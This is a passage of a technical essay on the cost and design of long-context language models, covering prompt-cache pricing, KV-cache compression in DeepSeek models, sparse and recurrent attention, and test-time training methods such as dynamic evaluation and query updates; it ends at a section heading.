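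These savings assume that every turn hits the cache, and actual runs come fairly close. In another of the tasks used by Pham and colleagues, an agent called mini-swe-agent sent GPT-5.6 Sol 1.41 million input tokens per problem, for an average total cost of $1.02. Without caching, it would have cost about $5.76.

Caching cuts the price of re-reading tokens to a tenth or less, but the number of tokens read still grows with the square of the number of turns. With GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the old context costs more than writing the new tokens from turn 14 onwards, and eight times as much by turn 100. An agent that runs for 200 turns instead of 100 writes twice as many tokens but reads four times as many.

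Cache reads are a large part of the bill in practice too. Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 work through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with its full history in context. It processed 20 million new input tokens and read 420 million from the cache. At list prices, the reads cost $210 of the $420 total. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose histories were shorter, cache reads made up about a quarter of the cost.

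A cache miss is expensive late in a long run. At turn 101, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's input normally costs $0.09. If the cache has expired, the server has to process and write all 202,000 tokens again, which costs $1.01. Anthropic's default cache lifetime is five minutes from the start of a request, including the time spent generating the response, so the cache can expire even if nobody takes a break. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns about agents that wait more than five minutes for a tool or a helper agent.

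Rewriting the history also breaks the cache match. Many agents limit context growth by compaction, replacing the conversation with a summary. Suppose the example agent does this after turn 100 and writes a summary of 10,000 tokens. Reading the old context one last time costs $0.08, generating the summary costs $0.20, and caching it costs $0.05. Each later turn then costs nearly $0.08 less, so the agent recovers the expense by the fifth turn after compaction. OpenAI likewise advises that a request can be cheaper after compaction even though less of it comes from the cache.

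### Surcharges for long prompts

Some providers raise their prices above a certain length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double the usual rates for input and caching, and 1.5 times the usual rate for output, for prompts of more than 272,000 input tokens. The higher rates apply to the full request, including the part below the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same rule. The example agent would pass the threshold at turn 137. With caching, input for a 200-turn run would cost about $27, more than five times as much as for 100 turns, and $9 of that would come from the surcharge.

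On Anthropic's current price list, only Claude Haiku 5.5 costs more for long prompts, at five times the usual price for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Anthropic used to apply a surcharge much like OpenAI's to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, starting at 200,000 tokens. It dropped the surcharge with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the news item *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing*.

Below these thresholds, the listed price of a token is the same at any length. Belcak and colleagues argue that this hides the cost of long contexts from users. They are partly right, but users also pay for cache reads, which grow with the context. A request to GPT-5.6 Sol that produces 500 tokens, a plausible amount for one step of an agent, costs 6.9 times as much with a fully cached context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. That is close to the steepest rise in serving cost that Belcak and colleagues measured.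 If the request produces 10,000 tokens, the long context costs only 1.5 times as much. The user pays for the cache read once per request, although the GPU repeats it for every output token. If OpenAI's costs behave like those of the open models, its prices are roughly in line with its costs for agents that take many short steps, but too low for long answers about long documents.

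## Cheaper attention and fixed-size memories

Qwen3-8B stores 147,456 bytes for every token of context and rereads all the stored data for each token it writes. Some newer models have cut both the storage and the reading more than a hundredfold while keeping the text in the context. As attention requires less of both, there is less reason to move a document into the weights.

### Storing less per token

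The cache's size per token is the product of four quantities, all of which designers have reduced: the number of layers that keep their own entries, the number of entries each of these layers keeps per token, the number of values in each entry, and the number of bytes per value.

Grouped-query attention, which Qwen3-8B uses, shortens each token's cache entry. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shortens it further. Each layer compresses a token's vector into a much smaller one, the latent, and caches only that. Learned matrices derive different keys and values for each head from the same latent. The model can apply the key matrices to the query instead of the cached latents, so it doesn't have to rebuild the keys for the whole context at every step.

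Storing cached numbers at lower precision saves memory. They usually take 16 bits each, though many models now use 8. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so a 4-bit cache also needs a scale for each small group of numbers. A model can also shrink the cache by merging neighbouring tokens into one entry or by sharing entries between layers.

A company blog post, three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), calculates the combined effect. The table shows how much cache each model would need for a million tokens, although the older models could not accept that many.

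| Model | Main change | Cache at a million tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 64 sets of keys and values per layer | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Grouped-query attention | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Latent attention | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 8-bit cache | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Fewer entries than tokens | 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Entries shared across layers, 4-bit cache | 0.89 GB |

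### Reading only part of the cache

Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Older text can still have an indirect effect, because each layer passes information forward by up to one window. With 40 layers and a window of 128 tokens, information can travel at most about 5,000 tokens. Most designs therefore combine sliding windows with a mechanism that covers the whole text.

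Sparse selection keeps the full cache but reads only the entries that matter for the current token. It works because the softmax usually gives most of the weight to a few entries. The difficulty is finding those entries without reading every key.

*LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) does this for existing models without retraining them. The method divides the cache into pages of 16 tokens and stores a compact summary of each page's keys. For every new token, it uses the summaries to estimate how much attention each page would get, then reads the original keys and values of the top pages. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M matched its full-attention average on a set of tasks longer than 100,000 tokens, while attending to about 2% of the text. Memory traffic falls by less than that figure suggests, because the model also scans all the summaries, which are 4–10% of the cache's size. At 512,000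 tokens, a decoding step took 10.1 milliseconds instead of 18.0.

Hwang also tested whether the selected pages contained the answer, using RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that includes finding a "needle", a fact hidden in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B found one kind of needle every time while attending to only 64 tokens per head. When Hwang removed the selected pages and kept the rest of the cache, the model never found the needle.

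Some tasks need more of the text. Counting the most common words failed with a limit of 64 tokens, even when the selection used exact attention scores instead of estimates. At the same limit, Qwen3-4B with exact selection scored 56% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems but 0% on the harder AIME 2026 competition, where the model writes out much longer reasoning. With 512 tokens, *LOCKS* matched the accuracy of full attention on AIME too.

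### DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek trains its models with these savings built in. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models with million-token windows. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

Nearly all their layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first, compressed sparse attention, stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a learned weighted average over eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. If the eight tokens of "The meeting moved from Monday to Thursday." line up with the groups far back in a long document, a single entry blends the whole sentence, with separate weights for each of the entry's 512 numbers. A small component called the indexer compares the current token with a short search key for every entry and selects the best matches, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in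 V4-Flash.

The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, a layer of the first kind in V4-Pro attends to 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and a layer of the second kind attends to all of its roughly 7,800 entries.

At that length, V4-Pro uses 10% as much cache memory as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 27% as much arithmetic per token, although it uses more weights for each token. DeepSeek says the V4 cache is about 2% of the size it would be with 8 key-value heads of length 128 at 16 bits, which is the arrangement in Qwen3-8B.

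*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights, not counting a separate lookup memory, and a still smaller cache. Only four of its 40 layers create long-range entries. Three are in the lower half of the network and each store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth is in the upper half and stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. The other layers reuse these entries, except for the first two, which have only a sliding window.

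An entry has 512 numbers at four bits each, which take 288 bytes including their scales. Its search key takes another 68. The total is

$$2.5 \times (288 + 68) = 890 \text{ bytes per token}$$

or 890 megabytes for a million tokens. The sliding windows add under 3 megabytes at any length. Qwen3-8B's cache would take 147 gigabytes for the same text.

When the model generates a token, each of the 38 layers with long-range attention attends to 512 selected entries and the last 128 tokens. Together, the layers read about 8 megabytes of these entries and recent tokens. Finding the entries requires much more reading, because the four layers that create entries also scan every search key, which comes to 170 megabytes at a million tokens. Four more layers make their own selections, but only from a shortlist of 16,384 entries. The model therefore still goes through its whole context for every token,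 but it reads 170 bytes per past token, compared with 147,456 for Qwen3-8B. As the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the arithmetic per output token rises by only a quarter.

V4.1-Flash also uses less compute for prefill. The upper half of the network takes its long-range entries from the output of the lower half, so all but the last 128 tokens of a prompt can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion weights for each prompt token and 16 billion for each output token.

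Small caches are also cheap to store. DeepSeek keeps the long-range entries for at least 72 hours, compared with OpenAI's default of 30 minutes, but keeps the sliding-window entries for only a few minutes. Once those expire, the model approximates them by reprocessing the last 128 tokens of the stored text. Continuing from the cache then doesn't give exactly the same result as a full prefill, but DeepSeek found that response quality barely changed.

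The effect of this compression on accuracy is hard to isolate, because DeepSeek changed the training data and model sizes at the same time. On MRCR, a retrieval test at a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that.

V4.1-Flash gives more reason to suspect that compression hurts performance on long texts. It has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. It scored about 6 points higher than V4-Flash on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 10 points higher on the programming test HumanEval. But on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, it scored 45.2 before post-training, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. Its harsher compression may have cancelled out a larger gain.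 DeepSeek reports no systematic loss in its own tests, but warns that selection errors could reduce quality in cases it has not tested.

The finished model still seems to perform well on long practical tasks. With a million-token window, it scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, compared with 89.1% for Claude Opus 5.

### Layers with a fixed-size state

Even at 890 bytes per token, the cache keeps growing as the text gets longer. Recurrent layers avoid this growth by replacing the cache with a fixed-size state.

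Linear attention is the simplest way to get there. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product $\phi(q)\,\phi(k)^\top$, where $\phi$ is a fixed or learned function. Leaving out the division that makes the weights sum to one, the output for a query $q$ is

$$\sum_i \phi(q)\,\phi(k_i)^{\top} v_i = \phi(q) \sum_i \phi(k_i)^{\top} v_i$$

The sum on the right doesn't involve the query. The layer can therefore keep a running total and discard the individual keys and values. Writing $k_t$ for the transformed key, it updates a matrix $S$ with each token:

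$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t$$

To read from the memory, it multiplies the query by $S_t$. If keys and values have length 128, one head's state contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Each new token takes the same amount of computation, whether it is the hundredth or the millionth.

A plain sum never forgets anything, so old material builds up. Mamba 2, a widely used recurrent layer, multiplies the old state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new pair, and computes that factor from the current token. Gated DeltaNet, which *FlashQLA* (2026) describes as a decay combined with a correction, also changes what it adds:

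$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top}\left(v_t - \alpha_t k_t S_{t-1}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the decayed memory currently returns for that key. Suppose a layer has stored "Monday" under a key for the day of the meeting, and the text later changes the day to "Thursday". A memory that only adds new values to old ones would then return a mixture of the two for that key. If the key has length one and $\beta_t$ is 1, Gated DeltaNet returns exactly "Thursday".

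*SDG* (2026) notes that the correction is also a gradient step on the squared error of the memory's output. Recurrent layers of this kind already make, on a small scale, the weight updates that test-time training applies to larger parts of a network.

Many designs mix these layers with full attention. One model in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) has one full-attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers, the same share as in Qwen 3 Coder Next. The cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with full attention in every layer, but it still grows with the text.

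Recurrent layers make prompt caching harder. A server can cut an ordinary KV cache at any token and continue from there, but it can't cut a recurrent state back to an earlier token, because the state combines everything up to one position. *FrontierReplay* (2026) saves the inputs to the recurrent layers and recomputes only those layers' states up to the position it needs. On the models tested, this took 6 to 37 times less compute per token than an ordinary prefill and produced bit-for-bit identical states.

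### What a fixed state cannot hold

A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ different values. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible texts of length $n$. If $V^n$ is larger than $2^b$, at least two different texts must leave the model in the same state, and it will then answer every question about them identically. It must be wrong about any detail in which they differ. A model that can recall every token of an arbitrary text therefore needs

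$$n \le \frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

No update rule or amount of training can avoid this limit. It also applies to an adapter or any other fixed set of weights used in place of a document.

However, this limit is very high. If a 128 × 128 state at 16 bits per entry replaced each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 query heads, the states would hold 302 million bits, enough in principle for 17.5 million tokens of arbitrary text. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token. The storage limit alone therefore doesn't explain why recurrent models already lose details at 4,000 tokens.

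The way these layers store information sets a tighter limit. A matrix with 128 rows can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 independent keys, and further pairs interfere with those already stored. Even if every head in the imaginary model stored different pairs, the total would be about 147,000. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes how later associations overwrite earlier facts when many compete. The layer also has to update its state before the question arrives. If the question came first, a small state would be enough, because the model could keep only the relevant fact.

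*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Josh Alman and Hantao Yu, 2024) establishes a separate limit, on running time. It proves that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, and that no algorithm can do so in substantially less than quadratic time. A recurrent model that reads the text once does only linear work, so it must fail on some inputs.

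The lower bound depends on a conjecture, roughly that no algorithm can solve general logic puzzles much faster than by trying every combination. When Alman and Yu wrote, the main evidence for it was that decades of research had found no such algorithm, and finding one would disprove it. The bound also covers only the hardest inputs, and a model can get around it by rereading the documents or writing out many intermediate steps. It doesn't rule out DeepSeek's approach, because the indexers still compare each token with every stored entry. Their total work therefore grows with the square of the length, though with a small constant.

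### How well fixed memories recall

Recurrent models lose details long before a million tokens. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) includes needle tests of several recurrent designs with 130 million weights. Gated DeltaNet-2 found the simplest kind of needle in 69% of texts of 1,024 tokens and 14% of texts of 4,096. The best existing design's score fell from 99% to 53%. These models are tiny and had little training, so larger ones should do better at the same lengths.

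*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models that began as ordinary transformers. Developers had replaced their full attention with linear attention and trained them further, which is much cheaper than training a recurrent model from scratch. The paper compared these models with the originals, which were limited to a sliding window and given no extra training. The window also included the first four tokens of the text, since transformers learn to put unneeded attention on those tokens and break down without them.

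On short tests of knowledge and reasoning, a window of just 64 tokens preserved 99% of the original models' average score. That says more about the tests than about the window, since these tests can hardly require memory of distant text. On longer tasks, the differences were large. All the results below are for Llama-3.1-8B and its variants on three needle tests at 4,096 tokens:

| Version | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
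|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Sliding window of 512 tokens | 19.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear attention with a 512-token window (LoLCATs) | 8.8% | 16.6% | 5.8% |

The sliding window did best, but its score is not evidence of good memory. A window of 512 tokens covers an eighth of the text, so it would contain about 12% of the needles if they were spread evenly. The converted model had a window of the same size but scored below 12% on two of the three tests, so its linear attention seems to have made its recall worse.

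The pattern mostly held at greater lengths. On RULER tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.6% with full attention and 22.7% with the 512-token window, while its best converted version scored 10.9%. But that version did slightly better than the windowed model on BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning problems in the text of books.

These results are strong evidence against conversions that use little training, but they don't settle much about recurrent models in general. LoLCATs had only 40 million tokens of training after the conversion, and Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids that keep some full attention. Still, every method with a fixed-size memory did much worse than full attention, whether it used a window or a recurrent state.

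### Recovering details from stored text

If the state can't hold the details, a system can keep the text and go back to it. *Resona* (2025) did this for linear recurrent models by splitting the context into chunks and retrieving the relevant ones, which improved their recall and question answering.

Such a system no longer has a fixed-size memory, but the part that grows needs little storage. A million tokens of plain text take up about 5 megabytes, much less than even V4.1-Flash's cache. In exchange, the system has to use compute to find the right passages and process them again.

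Selective re-reading also works for ordinary transformers, within limits. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) gives existing models a short window and retrieves the rest from storage. Averaged over 13 RULER tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored one point higher than with full attention at 128,000 tokens, while Mistral-7B scored about eight points lower at 32,000. Both had trouble when one lookup depended on another, as in following a variable through a series of assignments. Mistral-7B also lost accuracy when the text contained several similar facts and when it had to count words across the whole text.

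## Taking gradient steps on the prompt at run time

A model that retrieves passages from stored text must reprocess them each time it needs them. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep training the model on the text it is reading, without changing its design, so that the weights retain information from text that has left the window. Researchers call this dynamic evaluation, and it is older than the transformer.

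### Predict, measure, update

Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, set out the procedure. It cuts the text into short segments and goes through them in order:

1. The model predicts the next segment with its current weights.
2. The software records the loss.
3. It takes one gradient step on that loss.
4. The model moves on to the next segment with the new weights.

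The model trains on a segment only after predicting it, so it can't lower its recorded loss by memorising the answer. The update for segment $i$ also includes a term that pulls the weights back towards $W_0$, their values after the main training:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1}) + \lambda\,(W_0 - W_{i-1})$$

This makes the effect of each step fade at a rate set by $\lambda$, so recent text counts for more than old text.

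The method works because texts repeat themselves. A document that mentions a meeting on Thursday will probably use the words "meeting" and "Thursday" again, and a gradient step makes the model more likely to predict both.

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues introduced the idea in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010), updating the weights after every word. Krause and colleagues updated every five words and scaled the step separately for each weight. This cut the perplexity of a strong recurrent model from 66.1 to 44.3 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 44.3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 44 words.

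Transformers gained less from this method. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues applied it to Transformer-XL, an early transformer with a long memory. Its loss on another Wikipedia dataset fell from 0.99 to 0.94 bits per character, while a recurrent model's had fallen from 1.24 to 1.08. Krause and colleagues concluded that transformers already exploit more of the repetition on their own.

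### Updates against longer windows in 2024

Rannen-Triki and colleagues studied whether updates could replace a longer window. Their models are small by current standards, with 150 million to 1 billion weights and windows of 512 or 2,048 tokens, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They trained the models on web text, fine-tuned some of them on books published before 1919, and tested them on 100 other books totaling 11.8 million tokens. During testing, the models took a gradient step every 128 tokens.

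In a typical run, a fixed model had a loss of 2.26 per token. Updating the weights continuously reduced the loss to 2.23, and also restoring the original weights at the start of each book reduced it to 2.20, a perplexity about 6% lower than the fixed model's. Without the resets, the updated model was often worse than the fixed one at the start of a new book, because it had specialised in the previous books. Updating often took several thousand tokens to show a clear advantage.

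Updates made better use of computation than a longer window when the text was unfamiliar to the model. For models that had seen only web text, a 512-token window with updates gave lower loss than a 2,048-token window for the same amount of computation. After fine-tuning on 10,000 books, the longer window made better use of computation. Updates still helped, and a short window with updates could compete with a long one, but it sometimes needed more computation. Its remaining advantage was lower memory use.

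### Gwern's argument for small windows

The boldest claim for the method is in *Dynamic Evaluation*, a note on the essayist Gwern's website, which suggests that a model with dynamic evaluation may need a window of only a few thousand tokens to match models that need millions. A model with fixed weights has to use attention over the whole history again for each new token. If the model updates its weights as it reads, they already reflect the earlier text, and it needs the window only for the most recent text.

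According to the same footnote, a large enough window without updates will beat a short one with them. This concession doesn't contradict the argument about saving compute, because it concerns accuracy when the amount of compute doesn't matter. For the argument to succeed, a gradient step has to take little enough compute and store what a later question will need.

### What a gradient step costs

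A training pass takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. The forward pass multiplies each token's vector by every weight matrix. The backward pass then does two calculations of the same size for each matrix. One computes how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own gradients, and the other computes how the loss depends on the weights.

For Qwen3-8B with a 2,048-token window, a forward pass takes 6.95 billion multiply-adds per token for the weights and about 0.6 billion for attention. Training also needs the next-token probabilities at every position, which adds another 0.6 billion, while an ordinary prefill needs them only at the last. Three times the total is about 24.5 billion multiply-adds per token, however long the document is. Full attention has no such fixed rate, so the comparison depends on length:

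| Document length | Full-attention prefill | One pass of dynamic evaluation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.07 quadrillion | 0.20 quadrillion |
| 131,072 tokens | 3.4 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion |
| 1 million tokens | 154 quadrillion | 25 quadrillion |

The two methods take the same amount of computation at about 119,000 tokens. At a million, the updates take a sixth as much, so the computation count alone supports Gwern's argument. Answering afterwards also takes less computation, since the model has no long cache to scan.

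However, this advantage depends on compute-heavy attention and a single pass over the document. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only slightly more arithmetic per token at a million tokens than at 4,000, so tripling the compute for reading would probably not produce a net saving anywhere in that range. Repeated passes can also remove the advantage. Qwen3-8B breaks even at about 286,000 tokens with two passes and at 3.3 million with twenty.

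Dynamic evaluation in its original form also requires the provider to store a separate copy of the model for each user, as full fine-tuning does. For Qwen3-8B, that copy takes as much memory as the KV cache of 111,000 tokens, and the server can no longer read the weights once for a whole batch of users' requests. *Dynamic Evaluation* attributes the method's decline partly to the preference for models that are simple to deploy and serve many users at once.

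Krause and colleagues had already run into this problem and tried updating only a small added matrix. With 250,000 trainable parameters instead of 46 million, their recurrent model kept about two thirds of the gain. The modern equivalent is a LoRA adapter, which also avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights, so a training pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. But the backward pass must still go through the layers to reach the adapter's weights.

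*Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) measured how much time and memory gradient steps add to serving. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B with a rank-8 adapter on an Nvidia A10G GPU. After each 64-token answer about a short passage, the server took one gradient step on that answer. Six requests took 77 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for serving alone. The adapter has only about a million parameters, but peak GPU memory during serving rose from 3.0 to 16.1 GiB because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer and token, which a server normally discards. The code was simple and handled one request at a time, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. Dynamic evaluation can limit the memory by working in short segments, but a busy provider would still have to use memory that could otherwise hold other users' caches.

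### Better prediction, no better recall

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested dynamic evaluation on current models, and the first results look like a vindication of Gwern. Saka used a window of 2,048 tokens and took one gradient step every 128 tokens, changing only the MLP output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Because the backward pass could stop there, reading took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as without updates. On 20 books cut to 32,000 tokens each, Qwen3-1.7B had these losses per token:

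| Setting | Loss |
|---|---:|
| Fixed weights, 2,048-token window | 3.093 |
| Fixed weights, whole 32,000 tokens | 3.091 |
| Updated weights, 2,048-token window | 2.922 |

The short window with updates clearly beat one 16 times as long. But the long window hardly beat the short one without updates, because most words in a novel are predictable from the last few pages and the author's style. The loss on these books is therefore very weak evidence about performance on the tasks for which people want long contexts.

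Saka therefore ran tests where the answer depends on distant text. The model updated its weights as it read the whole document, then answered from the last 2,048 tokens and its new weights. For comparison, the same model with fixed weights answered once from the whole document and once from the last 2,048 tokens.

| Test and model | Whole document | Window only | Window and updated weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
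| RULER, 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |

The updates recovered essentially nothing, and tests on legal documents gave the same result. Saka explains that the gradient steps shift the model's output towards the document's vocabulary and style without linking a particular question to its answer. After many pages about rescheduled meetings, the updated model would give a higher probability to both "Thursday" and "Monday", which lowers the average loss but doesn't indicate which day is right.

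Models with recurrent layers gained little even in prediction. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, which use Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of their layers, improved by less than 1%. Gated DeltaNet's built-in updates probably left little for the extra gradient steps to add.

More training can store a fact in the weights. After one step on a new fact, Qwen3-4B answered 3% of questions about it correctly, the same as before. After 20 passes at a high learning rate, it always completed the fact in its original wording, but it answered only 50% of rephrased questions correctly, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt. Storing 30 facts this way also damaged the model's mathematical reasoning. With 20 passes, Qwen3-8B would break even at 3.3 million tokens and would still get half the rephrased questions wrong.

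This is strong evidence against Gwern's argument for ordinary models. It doesn't rule out the argument for models that learn to use such updates during their main training, like those of Tandon and colleagues. Saka also used plain gradient steps on a small part of each network, and updating a larger part might store more. But when Saka made 60% of the layers trainable in the 20-pass test, recall of rephrased facts fell to 37%.

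### Updating only the queries

Gradient steps may be more useful if the document stays in the context. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to help a model find information in its cache.

They start from a weakness of the softmax that they call score dilution. In the 12-token example about the meeting, "Thursday" received 76% of the attention. Suppose the same two sentences stand in a document of 100,000 tokens and all the added tokens score 0. The weight of "Thursday" falls to 0.05%, although its own score hasn't changed. In general, if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of the right one, its weight $\alpha$ has an upper limit:

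$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

"Thursday" would need a score of about 12.7 instead of 4 to get back to 76%. The required lead grows logarithmically with the length, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

Letting the model write out its reasoning first may not help. Each reasoning token uses the same query matrices, and Bansal and colleagues prove that, within one attention layer, the attention weight a reasoning token places on the right token limits how much of that token's value it can pick up.

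The proof covers the worst case, in which a large share of the text scores nearly as high as the right token. Trained models often do better, as Hwang's needle tests showed. But dilution seems to occur in harder searches. Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to find a one-line bug in code and let it reason before answering. As the code grew from 512 to 10,000 tokens, the share of attention on the faulty line fell from 64% to 12%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 10%.

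Query-only test-time training begins with an ordinary prefill of the whole document, then freezes the resulting KV cache. It picks a random span of 128 tokens, computes the next-token loss on that span with the cache available to attention, and takes a gradient step on the query matrices alone. After 32 such steps, the model answers the question using the updated query matrices and the original cache.

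The method limits computation by updating only the query matrices. Queries aren't stored, so it can change them and keep the cache. If the keys or values changed, the cache would no longer match the model, and every step would need another pass over the document. Bansal and colleagues calculate that one such step on 100,000 tokens takes as much arithmetic as generating about 120,000 tokens. Keeping the cache is an approximation, because the keys and values in the upper layers came from attention with the old queries. Each request also needs its own query matrices, which for Qwen3-8B take 1.2 gigabytes, as much as 8,192 tokens of cache.

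To explain why the steps should help, the paper considers a loss that rewards attention to the right token, with key $k^*$. A gradient step on that loss changes the query $q$ to

$$q + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(k^* - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all keys, weighted by their current attention. The query moves towards the right key and away from the crowd, and it moves furthest when attention is most spread out. However, the method doesn't train on this loss. It trains on next-token prediction in random spans, which may have nothing to do with the question. The derivation shows that changing the queries could correct dilution, and only experiments can show that these particular steps do.

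In the bug search, they did. At 10,000 tokens, the updated model put 35% of its attention on the faulty line and found it in 20% of cases, twice the rate with reasoning alone. At 512 tokens it did slightly worse than the reasoning model. The paper also reports results on parts of LongBench-v2 and of ZeroScrolls, a collection of question-answering and summarisation tasks on long documents. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

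| Method | LongBench-v2 | ZeroScrolls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Reasoning first | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| Query updates | 39.6 | 32.5 |

The paper's headline gains are 12.6 and 14.1 points over a model that answers directly. The gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points over a model that reasons first, which is how people now use models on hard questions. They are largest on tasks that require finding information. On some summarisation tasks, the updates made no difference or made results worse.

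The updates should add relatively little time for long documents, because prefill takes most of the time. For Qwen3-4B at 128,000 tokens, Bansal and colleagues report 234 seconds without updates and 247 with them. Those times look more like estimates than measurements, though. The updates add the same 13.66 seconds at 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the prefill time grows exactly in proportion to the length, when with full attention it should grow faster than that.

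### A retest with stronger baselines

The gains were smaller when Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried query updates on two other models in *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*. They trained small adapters on the query matrices for 16 steps and let the models reason at length both before and after the updates. On LongBench-v2, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score fell from 46.7% to 44.7% on texts below 64,000 tokens and rose from 30.7% to 34.0% on longer ones. The average gain across both models, two benchmarks and two length ranges was half a percentage point. Longer reasoning may therefore provide most of the original improvement without the updates, although the differences in setup could also explain the smaller gains.

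Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak results to training on random spans. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, training on random spans lowered accuracy on LongBench-v2 from 40.4% to 38.9%, while training on passages chosen by GPT-5.5, which had seen the correct answers, raised it to 45.9%. Since a real system wouldn't have the answers, they had the model pick relevant passages itself and trained it on those. This improved on the unmodified model in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. *Dynamic Evaluation* had proposed a similar method, which keeps the user's request in the window during the updates so that the model learns what matters for the task.

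This version processes more text than an ordinary model does. It goes through the whole document to choose the passages, reprocesses the text before each passage during training, and then answers with the full document in context. Zhu and colleagues say the added delay is the largest obstacle to practical use. They also discard the updated weights after each question, so someone with ten questions about the same contract would wait for ten rounds of training.

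## Models trained to keep learning as they read

The models in Saka's tests had learned to predict text with fixed weights, so their main training had not prepared them for gradient steps. Tandon and colleagues' method, TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training), takes the same kind of step as dynamic evaluation while the model reads, but its main training chooses the starting weights so that these steps will help.

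### A model without attention

Tandon and colleagues first explain the idea using a two-block transformer with its attention layers removed, which reads texts of 128 tokens. Without attention, no information moves between positions, so the model predicts each token only from the one before it. After "The meeting is on", for example, it predicts the next word from "on" alone.

Gradient steps give this model a memory. As in dynamic evaluation, it predicts token $t$ with its current weights $W_{t-1}$, then takes a gradient step on the loss $\ell_t$, which updates its MLPs and gives $W_t$. By the time it reaches "on", every earlier pair of words has slightly changed its weights.

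With ordinary starting weights, these steps barely improved the model's predictions. Ordinary training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0)$$

which is the loss of weights that never change. TTT-E2E instead minimises the loss that the model has while it is updating itself:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The only difference is the subscript on $W$. The model predicts token $t$ with the weights it has after $t-1$ steps, none of which used token $t$. During training, an inner loop takes these steps through a text, and an outer loop then adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to lower the average loss of the predictions made in the inner loop. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. With $W_0$ trained this way, the model without attention predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

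### Why training needs gradients of gradients

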